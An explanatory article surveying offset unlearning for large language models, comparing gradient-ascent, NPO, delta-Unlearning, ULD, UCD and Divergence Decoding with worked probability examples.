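# Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models: Removing Learned Content by Adjusting Output Distributions

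## What is unlearning, and what does an output offset change?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Large language models learn to predict how a text continues from huge collections of text, and requests for unlearning usually come from people who object to what a model can reproduce. In a typical case described in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a developer trains a model on a web crawl that includes a single Wikipedia article mentioning a private individual. The model can then answer factual questions about that person, who wants the information removed. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives such requests some legal force by letting people demand erasure of their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawing consent. Publishers also object to how their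 work is used, and *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

Deleting the article from the developer's files does not change a model that has already learned from it. The article's influence is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and the weights contain no separate entry for one person that an engineer could find and delete. Retraining the model from scratch without the article would remove its influence completely. But training one frontier model takes millions of GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), according to *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026), and the developer would have to retrain for every new batch of requests.

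A developer can reduce the retraining needed by training on the data in separate portions and saving the model's state after each one. If someone later asks for a text to be removed, the developer retrains only from the last state saved before the model was trained on that text. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that this gives a verifiable guarantee but can't be set up after training is complete. For models already trained without it, researchers look for approximations.

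### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

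As an invented example, suppose the text so far is "The novelist grew up in" and only three tokens can come next: "Leeds" with a logit of 5, "Paris" with 3 and "Rome" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If we subtract 3 from the logit of "Leeds" alone, "Leeds" drops to 24%, "Paris" rises to 67% and "Rome" to 9%. The most likely continuation has changed, although the model's weights have not. Subtracting 3 from all three logits would have left the probabilities unchanged, because softmax divides out the common factor and so depends only on the differences between logits.

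### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the training data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the training data whose influence it should preserve. The retrained model is a hypothetical model trained without the forget set. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines successful unlearning as producing a model that resembles the retrained model. Ren and colleagues write the same goal as a minimization over the output distributions a method can reach, where the aim is to find the one closest to the retrained model's by some chosen measure of distance.

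To meet this standard, a model must do more than stop revealing the answer. A model retrained without the Wikipedia article would still reply to a question about the person in fluent English, probably with a wrong guess. A model that outputs noise or refuses every question reveals nothing, but it doesn't meet the standard. Unlearning can also go too far. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that wants to test a model's decisions as though the 2008 financial crisis had not yet happened. If a well-informed observer before the crisis would have put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that has unlearned too much will give a lower probability, making the test worthless.

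For commercial models, nobody has a retrained model to compare with, because unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining, and outside auditors usually cannot see the training data either. Qiu and colleagues therefore set a looser practical goal, which is that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. Researchers call performance on everything else model utility. Experiments can still apply the stricter standard of comparison with a retrained model if they work at a scale where retraining is affordable.

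Building the forget set also takes work. A private individual asks a developer to forget a person, but unlearning methods take texts as input, so someone must first collect the passages or question-answer pairs that represent that person.

### Unlearning by further training

Most unlearning methods for existing models continue training them with a different objective. Ordinary training lowers a loss, which for language models is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Below, L(forget) and L(retain) are this loss on the forget and retain sets.

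Gradient ascent instead raises L(forget), or equivalently minimizes −L(forget), in the hope of reversing the steps by which the model learned the texts. It uses no retain set.

Gradient difference adds a loss term for the content the model should keep, and minimizes −L(forget) + L(retain). Each update makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while training it on the retain set.

KL minimization keeps the −L(forget) term but replaces the second term with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions on the retain set and the current model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimizing it keeps the model close to its original predictions, even when they were wrong, whereas gradient difference trains it to predict the retain set's actual text.

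In relabelling, the developer pairs each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I do not know the answer" and minimizes the ordinary loss on these new pairs plus L(retain), so no term is maximized. Maini and colleagues use a hundred different wordings of the refusal. They call the method "preference optimization", which is easily confused with the name of the next method.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They started from a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones, namely the forget set. With p for the current probability of a forget-set answer and p₀ for its probability under the original model, NPO minimizes

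(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Pushing p down lowers this loss, as in gradient ascent, but the loss can never fall below zero. Developers often add L(retain) here as well.

### Why the output can turn to gibberish

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. When the model gives a forget-set token a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is about 4.6. At one in a million the loss is 13.8, and at one in a billion it is 20.7. The person's details become impossible to recover in practice long before the probability falls to one in a billion, but lowering it further still improves the objective.

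In a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues find that the gradient for an example the model has already unlearned settles at a roughly constant size, when ideally it would shrink towards zero. Each further step of gradient ascent therefore moves the weights about as far as the last, and the model also uses those weights for grammar and every other fact. For a two-class model whose training inputs barely overlap, they also prove that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The theorem covers a toy model, but it fits what happens in large ones.

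Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, unlearned a document about Isaac Newton by gradient ascent with a KL term on the retain set. As training went on, they asked the model when and where Newton was born. After one epoch (one pass through the forget data), it still gave the right answer, Christmas Day 1642 in Woolsthorpe. After five, it apologised and said it did not know. After ten, it wrote "Sorry" and then repeated the word "Christmas" over and over. These replies are selected examples, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but Maini and colleagues also saw gibberish after as few as two epochs, even with methods that use retain data.

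A developer has to know when to stop, but Zhang and colleagues report that the right point varies from case to case, with no pattern they could find. For Newton, stopping at epoch five would have looked fine.

NPO's objective slows unlearning as it proceeds. It multiplies each example's gradient-ascent gradient by a weight, 2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the probability the model currently gives the example and p₀ is the original probability. At the start p equals p₀ and the weight is 1, so the two methods take the same first step. With β = 1, the weight falls to about 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth, so examples the model has already unlearned have little further effect on it. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 throughout and NPO becomes gradient ascent. (Ji and colleagues say this happens as β increases, which the formula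 contradicts.) NPO slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it, so the rest of the model still needs protection.

### Why a small retain set protects only part of what the model has learned

The retain term affects the weights only through the texts it includes. A weight change that makes the forget set less likely without changing predictions on the retain texts therefore improves the objective, even if it makes the model worse at French or chemistry.

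The Newton experiment shows this too. Aristotle was in the retain documents and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was not. Before unlearning, the model gave correct birth details for both. After five epochs, it still answered for Aristotle, but its output for Hinton was a statement that it did not know. After ten, both answers had become "Christmas". So the retain set delayed the damage to the material it covered, and a developer who tested only that material at epoch five would have missed the loss.

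A larger retain set would help, but it can hardly be large enough. When Ji and colleagues set out to unlearn the Harry Potter novels, 400 paragraphs of general web text had to represent everything else the model should keep. A larger set also makes unlearning more expensive. Maini and colleagues want the work of unlearning to grow with the size of the forget set, not the whole training corpus, so they use only one retain example for each forget example.

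The retain data also has to be chosen. Maini and colleagues find that unlearning most harms a model's performance on subjects close to the forget set, an effect they call knowledge entanglement. They suggest that texts close in meaning to the forget set would make good retain data, but expect finding them to be a challenge in itself. For the private individual, these texts might be articles about neighbours and colleagues.

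Relabelling avoids the unbounded loss but has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues observe that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forget set start saying it in response to commonsense questions too. Even when a model refuses only on the forget set, its refusals are not what a retrained model would write. This difference may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to block some content.

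Ji and colleagues trace both failures to a difference between the forget set, which is small and known, and the knowledge to be kept, which is vast and impossible to list. This seems right to me, and quite general. Any method that edits the large model directly has to preserve that knowledge without a full list of it.

### Correcting the scores instead

Offset unlearning leaves the weights of the large model, the target model, unchanged and corrects its next-token scores, or logits, as it generates text. At each step, the target model computes its logits as usual, and one or two much smaller auxiliary models compute logits from the same text. The software uses the auxiliary models' logits to calculate the offset, a correction for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds the offset to the target model's logits, applies softmax and picks a token. In the example above, the offset was −3 for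 "Leeds" and zero for the other two cities. On a question unrelated to the forget set, the offset should be nearly equal for all tokens, which leaves the answer as it would have been without the correction. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) stress in *UCD* that this procedure changes only the logits and does not compute a new large model.

Offset unlearning leaves the target model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps its knowledge of Hinton and chemistry, and only the offset can harm its answers. This is an advantage, but a badly trained small model can still produce a bad offset, and gradient ascent can ruin a small model as easily as a large one. The target model's weights also still reflect the article about the private individual, which matters if the request was for literal deletion.

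An offset changes the probability of each token before the model writes it, whereas a filter on finished answers passes or blocks text the model has already written. An offset also leaves the prompt unchanged, unlike unlearning by prompt, which puts instructions or counterexamples before the user's question. The developer therefore does not need to keep a growing list of sensitive items to insert into prompts, a practice that Huang and colleagues criticise as a privacy risk.

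The four main methods appeared over about two years. Huang and colleagues published δ-Unlearning in April 2024. Ji and colleagues published Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD) in June 2024 and described δ-Unlearning as concurrent work. Suriyakumar and colleagues published Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding (UCD) in June 2025, and Merchant and Levy published Divergence Decoding in May 2026.

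## Why can two small models tell a large one what to forget?

An offset assumes that the same training data changes the predictions of a small model and a large one in similar ways. Suppose a developer trains one small model on the article about the private individual and another without it. If the first model gives the person's home town a much higher probability than the second does, the article probably also raised the probability that the large model gives that town. The developer can measure this effect on the small models, which takes little compute, and subtract it from the large model's scores.

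At each step, the software applies one rule to every token in the vocabulary:

corrected logit = target logit + α × (clean auxiliary logit − contaminated auxiliary logit)

The contaminated auxiliary model has trained on the forget set and the clean one has not. The number α is the offset strength, and α = 0 gives back the target model's own output. δ-Unlearning, UCD and the linear version of Divergence Decoding all use this rule but obtain their auxiliaries differently. (In δ-Unlearning, a small model that has gone through unlearning takes the clean role and its own starting copy takes the contaminated one. ULD subtracts a single assistant model instead.)

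### From adding logits to multiplying probabilities

The rule adds and subtracts logits, but its effect is easier to see in probabilities. If S is the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary, taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

logit = log(probability) + log S

S differs from model to model and changes as the text grows, but at any one step a model has the same S for every token. Now write target(y), clean(y) and contaminated(y) for the probabilities that the three models give to token y. Replacing each logit in the rule gives

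corrected logit = log target(y) + α × [log clean(y) − log contaminated(y)] + c

where c collects the three log S terms. It doesn't depend on y. Softmax next takes the exponential, which turns sums into products:

exp(corrected logit) = target(y) × [clean(y) ÷ contaminated(y)]^α × exp(c)

Finally, softmax divides this by its sum over all tokens, which cancels the common factor exp(c):

corrected probability of y = target(y) × [clean(y) ÷ contaminated(y)]^α ÷ Z

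where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both Huang and colleagues and Merchant and Levy give this form. The target model's probability for each token is multiplied by a ratio that the auxiliaries supply. A ratio below 1 pushes the token down relative to the others, and a ratio above 1 pushes it up.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks which genre an author writes in, the forget set contains the answer (geology), and only three tokens can come next.

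| Token | Target | Contaminated auxiliary | Clean auxiliary | Ratio (clean ÷ contaminated) | Result, α = 0.5 | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geology | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| mythology | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| history | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

For α = 1, the products are 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 for geology, 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 for mythology and 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 for history. They add up to 0.625, and dividing each by that sum gives the column in the table. For α = 0.5, the ratios 0.25 and 4 become their square roots, 0.5 and 2, and for α = 2 they become their squares, 0.0625 and 16.

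The target model initially gives geology 15 to 1 odds over mythology. The auxiliaries' ratios for the two differ by a factor of 16, so α = 1 divides those odds by 16 and puts mythology just ahead. α = 2 divides them by 256. Mythology stays one and a half times as likely as history throughout, because the auxiliaries give both the same ratio and so don't change the target model's odds between them.

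Whether α = 1 is enough depends on how the software picks tokens. At that setting, greedy decoding would always produce "mythology", but random sampling would still produce "geology" in more than a third of answers. In a real test with similar results, Huang and colleagues asked their system for the genre of Hina Ameen, a fictitious author. It answered "geology" at α = 0.5 and "mythology" at α = 1.

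For a question outside the forget set, such as the capital of France, both auxiliaries might give Paris 0.70, Lyon 0.20 and Nice 0.10, while the target model gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The ratio between the auxiliaries' probabilities is then 1 for every answer, so the target model's output stays the same for any α. The auxiliaries' lower probability for Paris does no harm because the formula uses only the ratio between them.

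Two variants of the rule use the difference between the auxiliary models in other ways. Suriyakumar and colleagues also propose contrastive suppression, which lowers the logits of tokens that the contaminated auxiliary scores higher than the clean one does, but never raises any. In the example, it would multiply geology's probability by 0.25 and leave the other two unchanged, which after rescaling happens to give the same result as the α = 0.5 column. Merchant and Levy offer a rank version that bans the k tokens whose scores in the contaminated auxiliary most exceed those in the clean one. With k = 1, it removes geology and splits the probability 60 to 40 between mythology and history. Because it uses rank, it bans k tokens even on a question about Paris where all the differences are tiny, which is harmless unless one of those tokens is the right answer.

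### When the correction is exact

The ideal correction multiplies target(y) by retrained(y) ÷ target(y), where retrained(y) is the retrained model's probability, to give retrained(y). Nobody has the retrained model, so an offset uses [clean(y) ÷ contaminated(y)]^α in place of that ratio. Merchant and Levy connect this to importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights samples from an available distribution to represent an unavailable one. But importance sampling uses the true ratio between the two distributions as its weight, whereas an offset takes its ratio from smaller models.

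Suriyakumar and colleagues identify two situations in which the stand-in is perfect. In one, the auxiliaries are identical to the large models, so that the contaminated auxiliary is the target model itself and the clean auxiliary is the retrained model. With α = 1,

log target(y) − [log target(y) − log retrained(y)] = log retrained(y)

This is only a sanity check, as they say themselves, because a developer who had the retrained model would simply use it.

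Their Proposition 1 covers auxiliaries that are smaller than the target. It assumes that for every token y

log contaminated(y) − log clean(y) = m × [log target(y) − log retrained(y)]

The left side is the small models' shift, meaning how much the forget set raised the token's log-probability, and the bracket on the right is the large models' shift. The constant m must be the same for all tokens. Setting α = 1/m in the rule then gives

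log target(y) − (1/m) × m × [log target(y) − log retrained(y)] = log retrained(y)

So the small models don't have to shift as far as the large ones, as long as they shift in proportion. Adding the same constant to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the shifts only have to be proportional after allowing for such a constant.

The worked example satisfies this weaker condition if we suppose that the retrained model, like the clean auxiliary, would have given 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. Training on the forget set multiplied the odds of geology against mythology by 16 in the small model and by 36 in the large one. The constant m is therefore log 16 ÷ log 36, or about 0.77, and the right strength is 1/m, or about 1.29. With α = 1.29, the formula gives 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. With α = 2, geology gets 0.03, well below the retrained model's 0.20, and this over-unlearning would spoil the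 bank's test.

Larger auxiliaries should need a smaller α if their shift is closer in size to the target's. With a target of eight billion parameters (weights), Merchant and Levy got their best results at an α of 1.5 with one-billion-parameter auxiliaries and 1.2 with three-billion-parameter ones. This matches the prediction, but two data points also fit many other explanations.

### What if the shifts are not in proportion?

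The proposition follows from its assumption by simple algebra, so the argument depends on that assumption. Even on a generous reading, the assumption doesn't fully match practice, because it lets m vary from one prompt to the next, while a developer normally sets one α for all prompts. If the large model memorised one person's details thoroughly and another's faintly, and the small model memorised both equally well, no single α suits both.

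Suriyakumar and colleagues don't expect strict proportionality, but they argue that the method still works approximately if the small models' shift divided by the large model's shift lies between two positive bounds, c₁ and c₂, for every token that the forget set made more likely. They recommend an α between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁. If the bounds are 0.5 and 1, for example, α can be between 1 and 2. At α = 1, the offset removes the whole shift from tokens with a ratio of 1, but only half of it from tokens with a ratio of 0.5. At α = 2, it removes twice the shift from the first group and the whole shift from the second. Wide bounds therefore allow large errors. The bounds also apply only to tokens that the forget set made more likely, so they don't limit how far the offset can raise other tokens. Suriyakumar and colleagues present this argument as initial intuition and acknowledge in their conclusion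 that the method has no rigorous guarantee beyond the proposition.

The assumption most obviously fails when the small model never learned the fact. Suppose the contaminated auxiliary trained on the author's profile but did not retain the genre, so that both auxiliaries give 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. Every ratio is then 1, and the output remains 90% geology. No value of α helps, because m is zero. The developer gets no warning, because the auxiliaries agree just as they did about Paris.

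*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. Its example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large model has learned the right city but has no training in answering questions, so it might equally well continue with his year of birth. A small model trained to follow instructions responds with a place but has not learned which one is correct. Adding the difference between this small model and its untrained version makes the large model respond with a place, and the large model's own knowledge determines which place. Mitchell and colleagues wanted this result, but in unlearning it would mean that the large model still reveals what it was supposed to forget.

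Developers can reduce the risk by training the contaminated auxiliary directly on the forget set until it reproduces the answers. But a large model can combine a fact it is meant to forget with others it has learned, or recognise it in an indirect question, and a small model may be unable to do either. In an extreme case, Merchant and Levy replaced the auxiliaries with trigram models, which predict each token from only the two before it. The trigram models did surprisingly well on some questions close to the wording of the training text, but failed almost entirely on a benchmark with more complex questions.

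If the contaminated auxiliary has learned only one wording of a fact, the offset can suppress that wording and promote a near-synonym that reveals the same fact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target model gives geology 0.60, mineralogy 0.30, mythology 0.06 and history 0.04, and that either of the first two words would reveal what the author writes about. The contaminated auxiliary has learned only "geology", so the ratio is 0.25 for that token and 4 for the other three. At α = 1, geology falls to 0.09, but mineralogy rises to 0.69. At α = 2, mineralogy rises further, to 0.75. A test that searched the output only for "geology" would count this as a success.

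### Where the idea came from

This arithmetic was not invented for unlearning. Its general form is the product of experts, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1999, as Merchant and Levy recount. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that several models give to the same outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. One model's high probability can make an outcome likely in an average, but in a product a near-zero probability from any model nearly rules it out. The offset formula adds division by giving the contaminated auxiliary model a negative exponent, so a higher probability from that model counts against a token.

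In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the complete formula, including α, to control the tone of generated text. They trained an "expert" on harmless online comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, then added the difference between their logits to the logits of OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. GPT-2 Large alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. This fell to 13% with an expert and anti-expert of the same size as GPT-2 Large, and to 12% with a pair built on the smallest GPT-2, although the smaller pair made the text somewhat less fluent. For toxicity, at least, the difference between two small models' logits could be used to steer a larger model.

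UCD takes its name from contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) to make long passages less repetitive and more coherent. The method needs no training and only two models. It scores each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, on the reasoning that small models show the same faults more strongly. UCD's three-model formula, however, is the one used in DExperts. The UCD paper reports that Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, but their α is a different parameter, a threshold that discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the large model's most likely token.

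They need the threshold because a ratio alone can favour absurd tokens. In one of their examples, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, in a passage where it made no sense. The small model gave it a far lower probability, so it had the highest ratio, about 37,500. An offset is safer because the target model's own probability remains in the product. At α = 1, a ratio of that size would raise NetMessage only to about one in ten thousand. At α = 2, the ratio is squared, and the token would take about 80% of the probability if the ratios for ordinary tokens were near 1. The probabilities from two auxiliaries of the same size should rarely differ this much, but a strong offset could produce gibberish this way. Liu and colleagues guarded against it in DExperts by discarding the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the difference. The formulas for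 δ-Unlearning, UCD and linear Divergence Decoding include no such step.

Two later papers used the formula, with α fixed at 1, to transfer the effects of training from small models to large ones. The Yo-Yo Ma example comes from emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues developed to study what a model gains from each stage of its training. They combined what a model of one size learned in the first stage, training on general text, with what a model of another size learned in the second, training as an assistant. Using a larger model in the first stage mostly made answers more factual, and using a larger one in the second mostly made them more helpful.

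Their derivation applies the ratio to whole answers, which would mean rescaling over every possible text. No computer can do that, so they rescale one token at a time, as offset unlearning does. If the corrected probabilities match the retrained model's at every step, this loses nothing, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Otherwise, the correction may not account for what comes later. It may let the model begin a sentence that has only one natural ending, and change the probabilities only when the forbidden word is due.

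In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) had a more practical aim. They wanted to get the benefit of training a large model without changing its weights. Using Meta's Llama 2 models, they calculated the difference between the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter chat model and those of its untuned version, then added it to the outputs of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. Averaged over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion model and the chat version that Meta had trained directly.

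That average is the best evidence from this line of work that a small model's shift resembles a large one's, but the individual results vary a good deal. On arithmetic word problems, the combination closed only about half the gap between the untuned model and the chat model, scoring 32% against their 10% and 52%. When Liu and colleagues tried to transfer programming skill from a 7-billion code model, the combination did worse than the small code model alone in three of four comparisons. They also found that chat tuning most affected tokens related to reasoning and style.

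This earlier work is mixed evidence that the method will suit unlearning, because a forget set consists of content and the formula seems to transfer style more reliably. It can transfer facts, as Liu and colleagues showed when they used small models to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events. Unlearning is also easier in one respect. To transfer programming skill, the offset has to help produce a long run of correct tokens, but to hide an author's genre it may only have to make one token less likely than the alternatives. It is harder to reduce the probability of every other wording of the same fact by the right amount, and the earlier work didn't test this.

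## How are the models behind the offset trained?

What an offset hides depends on how the developer trained the small models that supply it. The four methods use similar arithmetic at decoding time but train their small models very differently. δ-Unlearning applies unlearning to a small model, while ULD trains one to memorise the forget set. UCD and Divergence Decoding use ordinary training and get the offset from a difference in training data.

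### δ-Unlearning: an unlearning loss on the combined output

Huang and colleagues start with two identical copies of a small model. The offset is the difference between the two copies' logits, so it is zero at first and the system behaves exactly like the target model. Training changes only one copy, while the other copy and the target model stay frozen. The offset changes as the trained copy's predictions diverge from the frozen copy's.

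The loss is computed from the combined output, the probabilities that the target model and the offset produce together. Gradient ascent, for example, lowers the average log-probability that the combination gives to the tokens of each forget-set answer. Any unlearning objective can be used this way, and Huang and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and relabelling.

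Computing the loss on the combined output matters when the small model has learned less than the target. In the earlier question about an author's genre, the target model gives geology 0.90, mythology 0.06 and history 0.04. Suppose the small model never learned the answer and gives 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. Unlearning the small model by itself would have little probability to remove from geology. But the combined output starts at 90% geology, so training keeps changing the trainable copy until that figure falls. For the combination to reach 36% at α = 1, the trainable copy has to lower its probability for geology from 20% to about 1.5%. δ-Unlearning can therefore suppress an answer that its small model never learned, at least for questions close to the training data. On an indirect question, the target model might still infer the answer while the trainable copy responds as it would to any unrelated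 question.

The combination rule can be rearranged to separate what training changes from what it doesn't:

combined logit = (target logit − α × frozen copy's logit) + α × trainable copy's logit

The training texts are fixed, so the two frozen models' logits on them never change. The developer can run both models once over the texts, store the logits, and then train with only the small copy loaded. Huang and colleagues say that this takes less time than fine-tuning the large model, because training updates far fewer weights. The developer needs access only to the large model's logits, not its weights.

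All three models run at every decoding step. A developer can train a separate copy for each removal request, then store and swap the copies while keeping a single target model.

### Does δ-Unlearning inherit the faults of gradient ascent?

Ji and colleagues argue that changing which model gets trained doesn't help if the objective stays the same, so the output can still turn to gibberish and the system can still lose knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover.

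For gradient ascent, the first of these follows from the formula. Let P be the combined probability of the unwanted token. The rate at which log P changes with the trainable copy's logit for that token is

α × (1 − P)

With α = 1, this is 0.1 when P is 0.90, 0.64 when P is 0.36, and 0.99 when P is 0.01, so the push on the small model gets stronger as the answer becomes less likely. Nothing limits the size of the offset, so if the trainable copy collapses into repeating one word, the combined output can collapse too, even though the target model's weights are unchanged.

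The second fault carries over for a similar reason. The trainable copy uses the same weights for every subject, so training it to avoid some answers also changes its predictions on subjects missing from the retain set. The frozen copy's predictions stay the same, so the offset on those subjects is no longer zero.

Ji and colleagues also tested a version of δ-Unlearning on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When trained with gradient ascent and a KL term, it answered "yesyesyesyes" to both a question about an author it should forget and one about an author it should remember. It gave the same answer to both questions when gradient ascent was replaced with NPO, which has a bounded loss.

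This is weaker evidence against the original method than it looks. Ji and colleagues could not find the official code, so they wrote their own. For the auxiliaries they used Llama-2-chat, whose smallest version is as large as their target model, so they didn't test small auxiliaries. They also trained at one fixed learning rate. Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the system's answers overlapped with the true ones about as much as a retrained model's answers did, which in effect stops the training before it goes too far. A developer with a real removal request has no retrained model to compare against. The objection therefore holds for gradient ascent as an objective, but it doesn't show that every run of δ-Unlearning collapses. Relabelling avoids the unbounded loss altogether.

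### ULD: learning what the target should forget

Ji and colleagues reverse the task. They train a single assistant model to remember the forget set, and at decoding time they subtract its logits from the target's:

corrected logit = target logit − α × assistant logit

The assistant should give the true answer a high probability on questions about the forget set, so that subtraction lowers that answer's probability. On anything else, it should give every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

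A uniform distribution has the same logit for every token, so subtracting it shifts all the target's logits by the same amount and leaves its answer unchanged. For instance, if the assistant gives Leeds, Paris and Rome a logit of 2 each and α is 0.75, the target's logits for all three fall by 1.5.

To get an assistant like this, Ji and colleagues minimize the sum of two losses:

forget-set loss + β × uniformity loss

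The forget-set loss is the ordinary training loss on the forget set. At each position in the retain texts, the uniformity loss averages −log(p) over every token in the vocabulary, regardless of which token comes next. In the paper's experiments, the uniformity loss had a weight β of 6.5, so training emphasised uniformity on the retain texts much more than memorising the forget set.

Both losses have a minimum. The ordinary loss is zero when the assistant predicts the forget set perfectly. The uniformity loss is lowest, at log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary have probability 1/V. With three tokens, that minimum is about 1.10, while a lopsided prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gives a loss of about 3.08. As the assistant approaches either minimum, the corresponding gradient shrinks towards zero and further training changes little. In gradient ascent, by contrast, every extra step still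 improves the objective.

Ji and colleagues also argue that a small retain set no longer matters much, because the assistant only has to lack knowledge outside the forget set, and it can lack knowledge of chemistry without training on any chemistry texts. This argument is incomplete, because lacking that knowledge doesn't make the output distribution uniform. A model that has learned only English grammar still gives some next words higher probability than others, and the assistant has to learn from a limited number of texts to produce a uniform distribution on all text outside the forget set.

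It seems to manage this on TOFU. When Ji and colleagues removed all the ordinary retain examples and kept only altered versions of the forget set, model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.61 and forget quality from 0.52 to 0.22. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the system's answers differ from a retrained model's, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as a pass. TOFU measures utility with short questions about writers and general facts, so the result gives little evidence of how the assistant behaves on other text, such as computer code.

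### Why ULD needs a filter

Subtracting a single model can make nonsense tokens likely, a problem the two-auxiliary methods largely avoid. Suppose the memorising assistant assigns 98% to geology and 1% each to mythology and history. With α = 0.75, the value used on TOFU, geology falls from 90% to 22% in the corrected output, as intended, while mythology rises to 47% and history to 31%. But if the vocabulary also includes a nonsense token with a probability of one in a million in the target model and one in a billion in the assistant, that token ends up with 58% of the probability, because subtracting the assistant's very low score raises it so much.

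Ji and colleagues therefore apply a filter of the kind used in contrastive decoding. They report a filter rate of 0.01 but don't give the formula. If the filter works as it does in contrastive decoding, it would discard every token less than a hundredth as likely as the target model's most likely token, which would remove the nonsense token and keep mythology and history. But once the target model gives an answer a probability above about 99%, no alternative would pass the filter, and the subtraction would have nothing to replace the answer with.

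The filter may also help with grammar. An assistant that has memorised a sentence gives a high probability to its "the" and "of" as well as to its facts, and subtraction penalises all of them. With two auxiliary models, both give "the" a high probability, so their scores for it nearly cancel. ULD has no second auxiliary, so it relies on the target model giving grammatical words a high enough probability.

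### An assistant made from the target's own layers

ULD builds its assistant from the target model's own layers, so it doesn't need a separate small model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final component, the language model head, converts the last layer's output into logits. Ji and colleagues take the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and attach the same head directly to the eighth. The resulting assistant automatically has the same vocabulary as the target model.

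They freeze all of these copied weights and add LoRA layers, small matrices that adjust a frozen layer's output. They train only the LoRA layers, which contain just under 20 million weights, compared with about 6.7 billion in the target model. The developer needs access to the target model's weights to copy the layers, whereas δ-Unlearning needs only its logits.

### Teaching the assistant more than one wording

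Ji and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the forget set so that the assistant doesn't suppress only one wording of a fact. For TOFU, GPT-3.5 rewrites each question and answer separately, giving two new versions of every pair. When the forget set covers 10% of the authors, its 400 pairs become 1,200. A developer handling a privacy request might prefer a local model, since paraphrasing through an outside service means sending it the text to be forgotten.

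GPT-3.5 also writes two wrong answers for each question, like those in a multiple-choice test. These go into the retain data, on which training pushes the assistant towards uniform predictions. Without them, the assistant might memorise the general form of an answer about an author and then suppress correct answers about other authors.

Removing the paraphrases from the training data cut forget quality from 0.52 to 10⁻⁹. Removing the wrong answers barely changed forget quality but lowered model utility from 0.62 to 0.55. The gradient-based methods did worse when Ji and colleagues gave them the same extra data, so ULD's advantage doesn't come simply from having more examples. Using paraphrases requires preparing suitable data for each new kind of forget set, which the paper lists among its limitations. For the Harry Potter books, Ji and colleagues paraphrased passages but added no wrong versions,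 and used ordinary web text as retain data.

### UCD: two ordinary training runs

Suriyakumar and colleagues train UCD's two auxiliary models with the ordinary next-token loss. Both start as copies of a small base model that has never seen the forget set. They fine-tune the contaminated auxiliary only on the forget set and the clean one only on the retain set. The target model is not used until decoding, when all three models run together. In their main experiments, the auxiliaries were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the target was the 13-billion version. They tried α at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and reported the best result.

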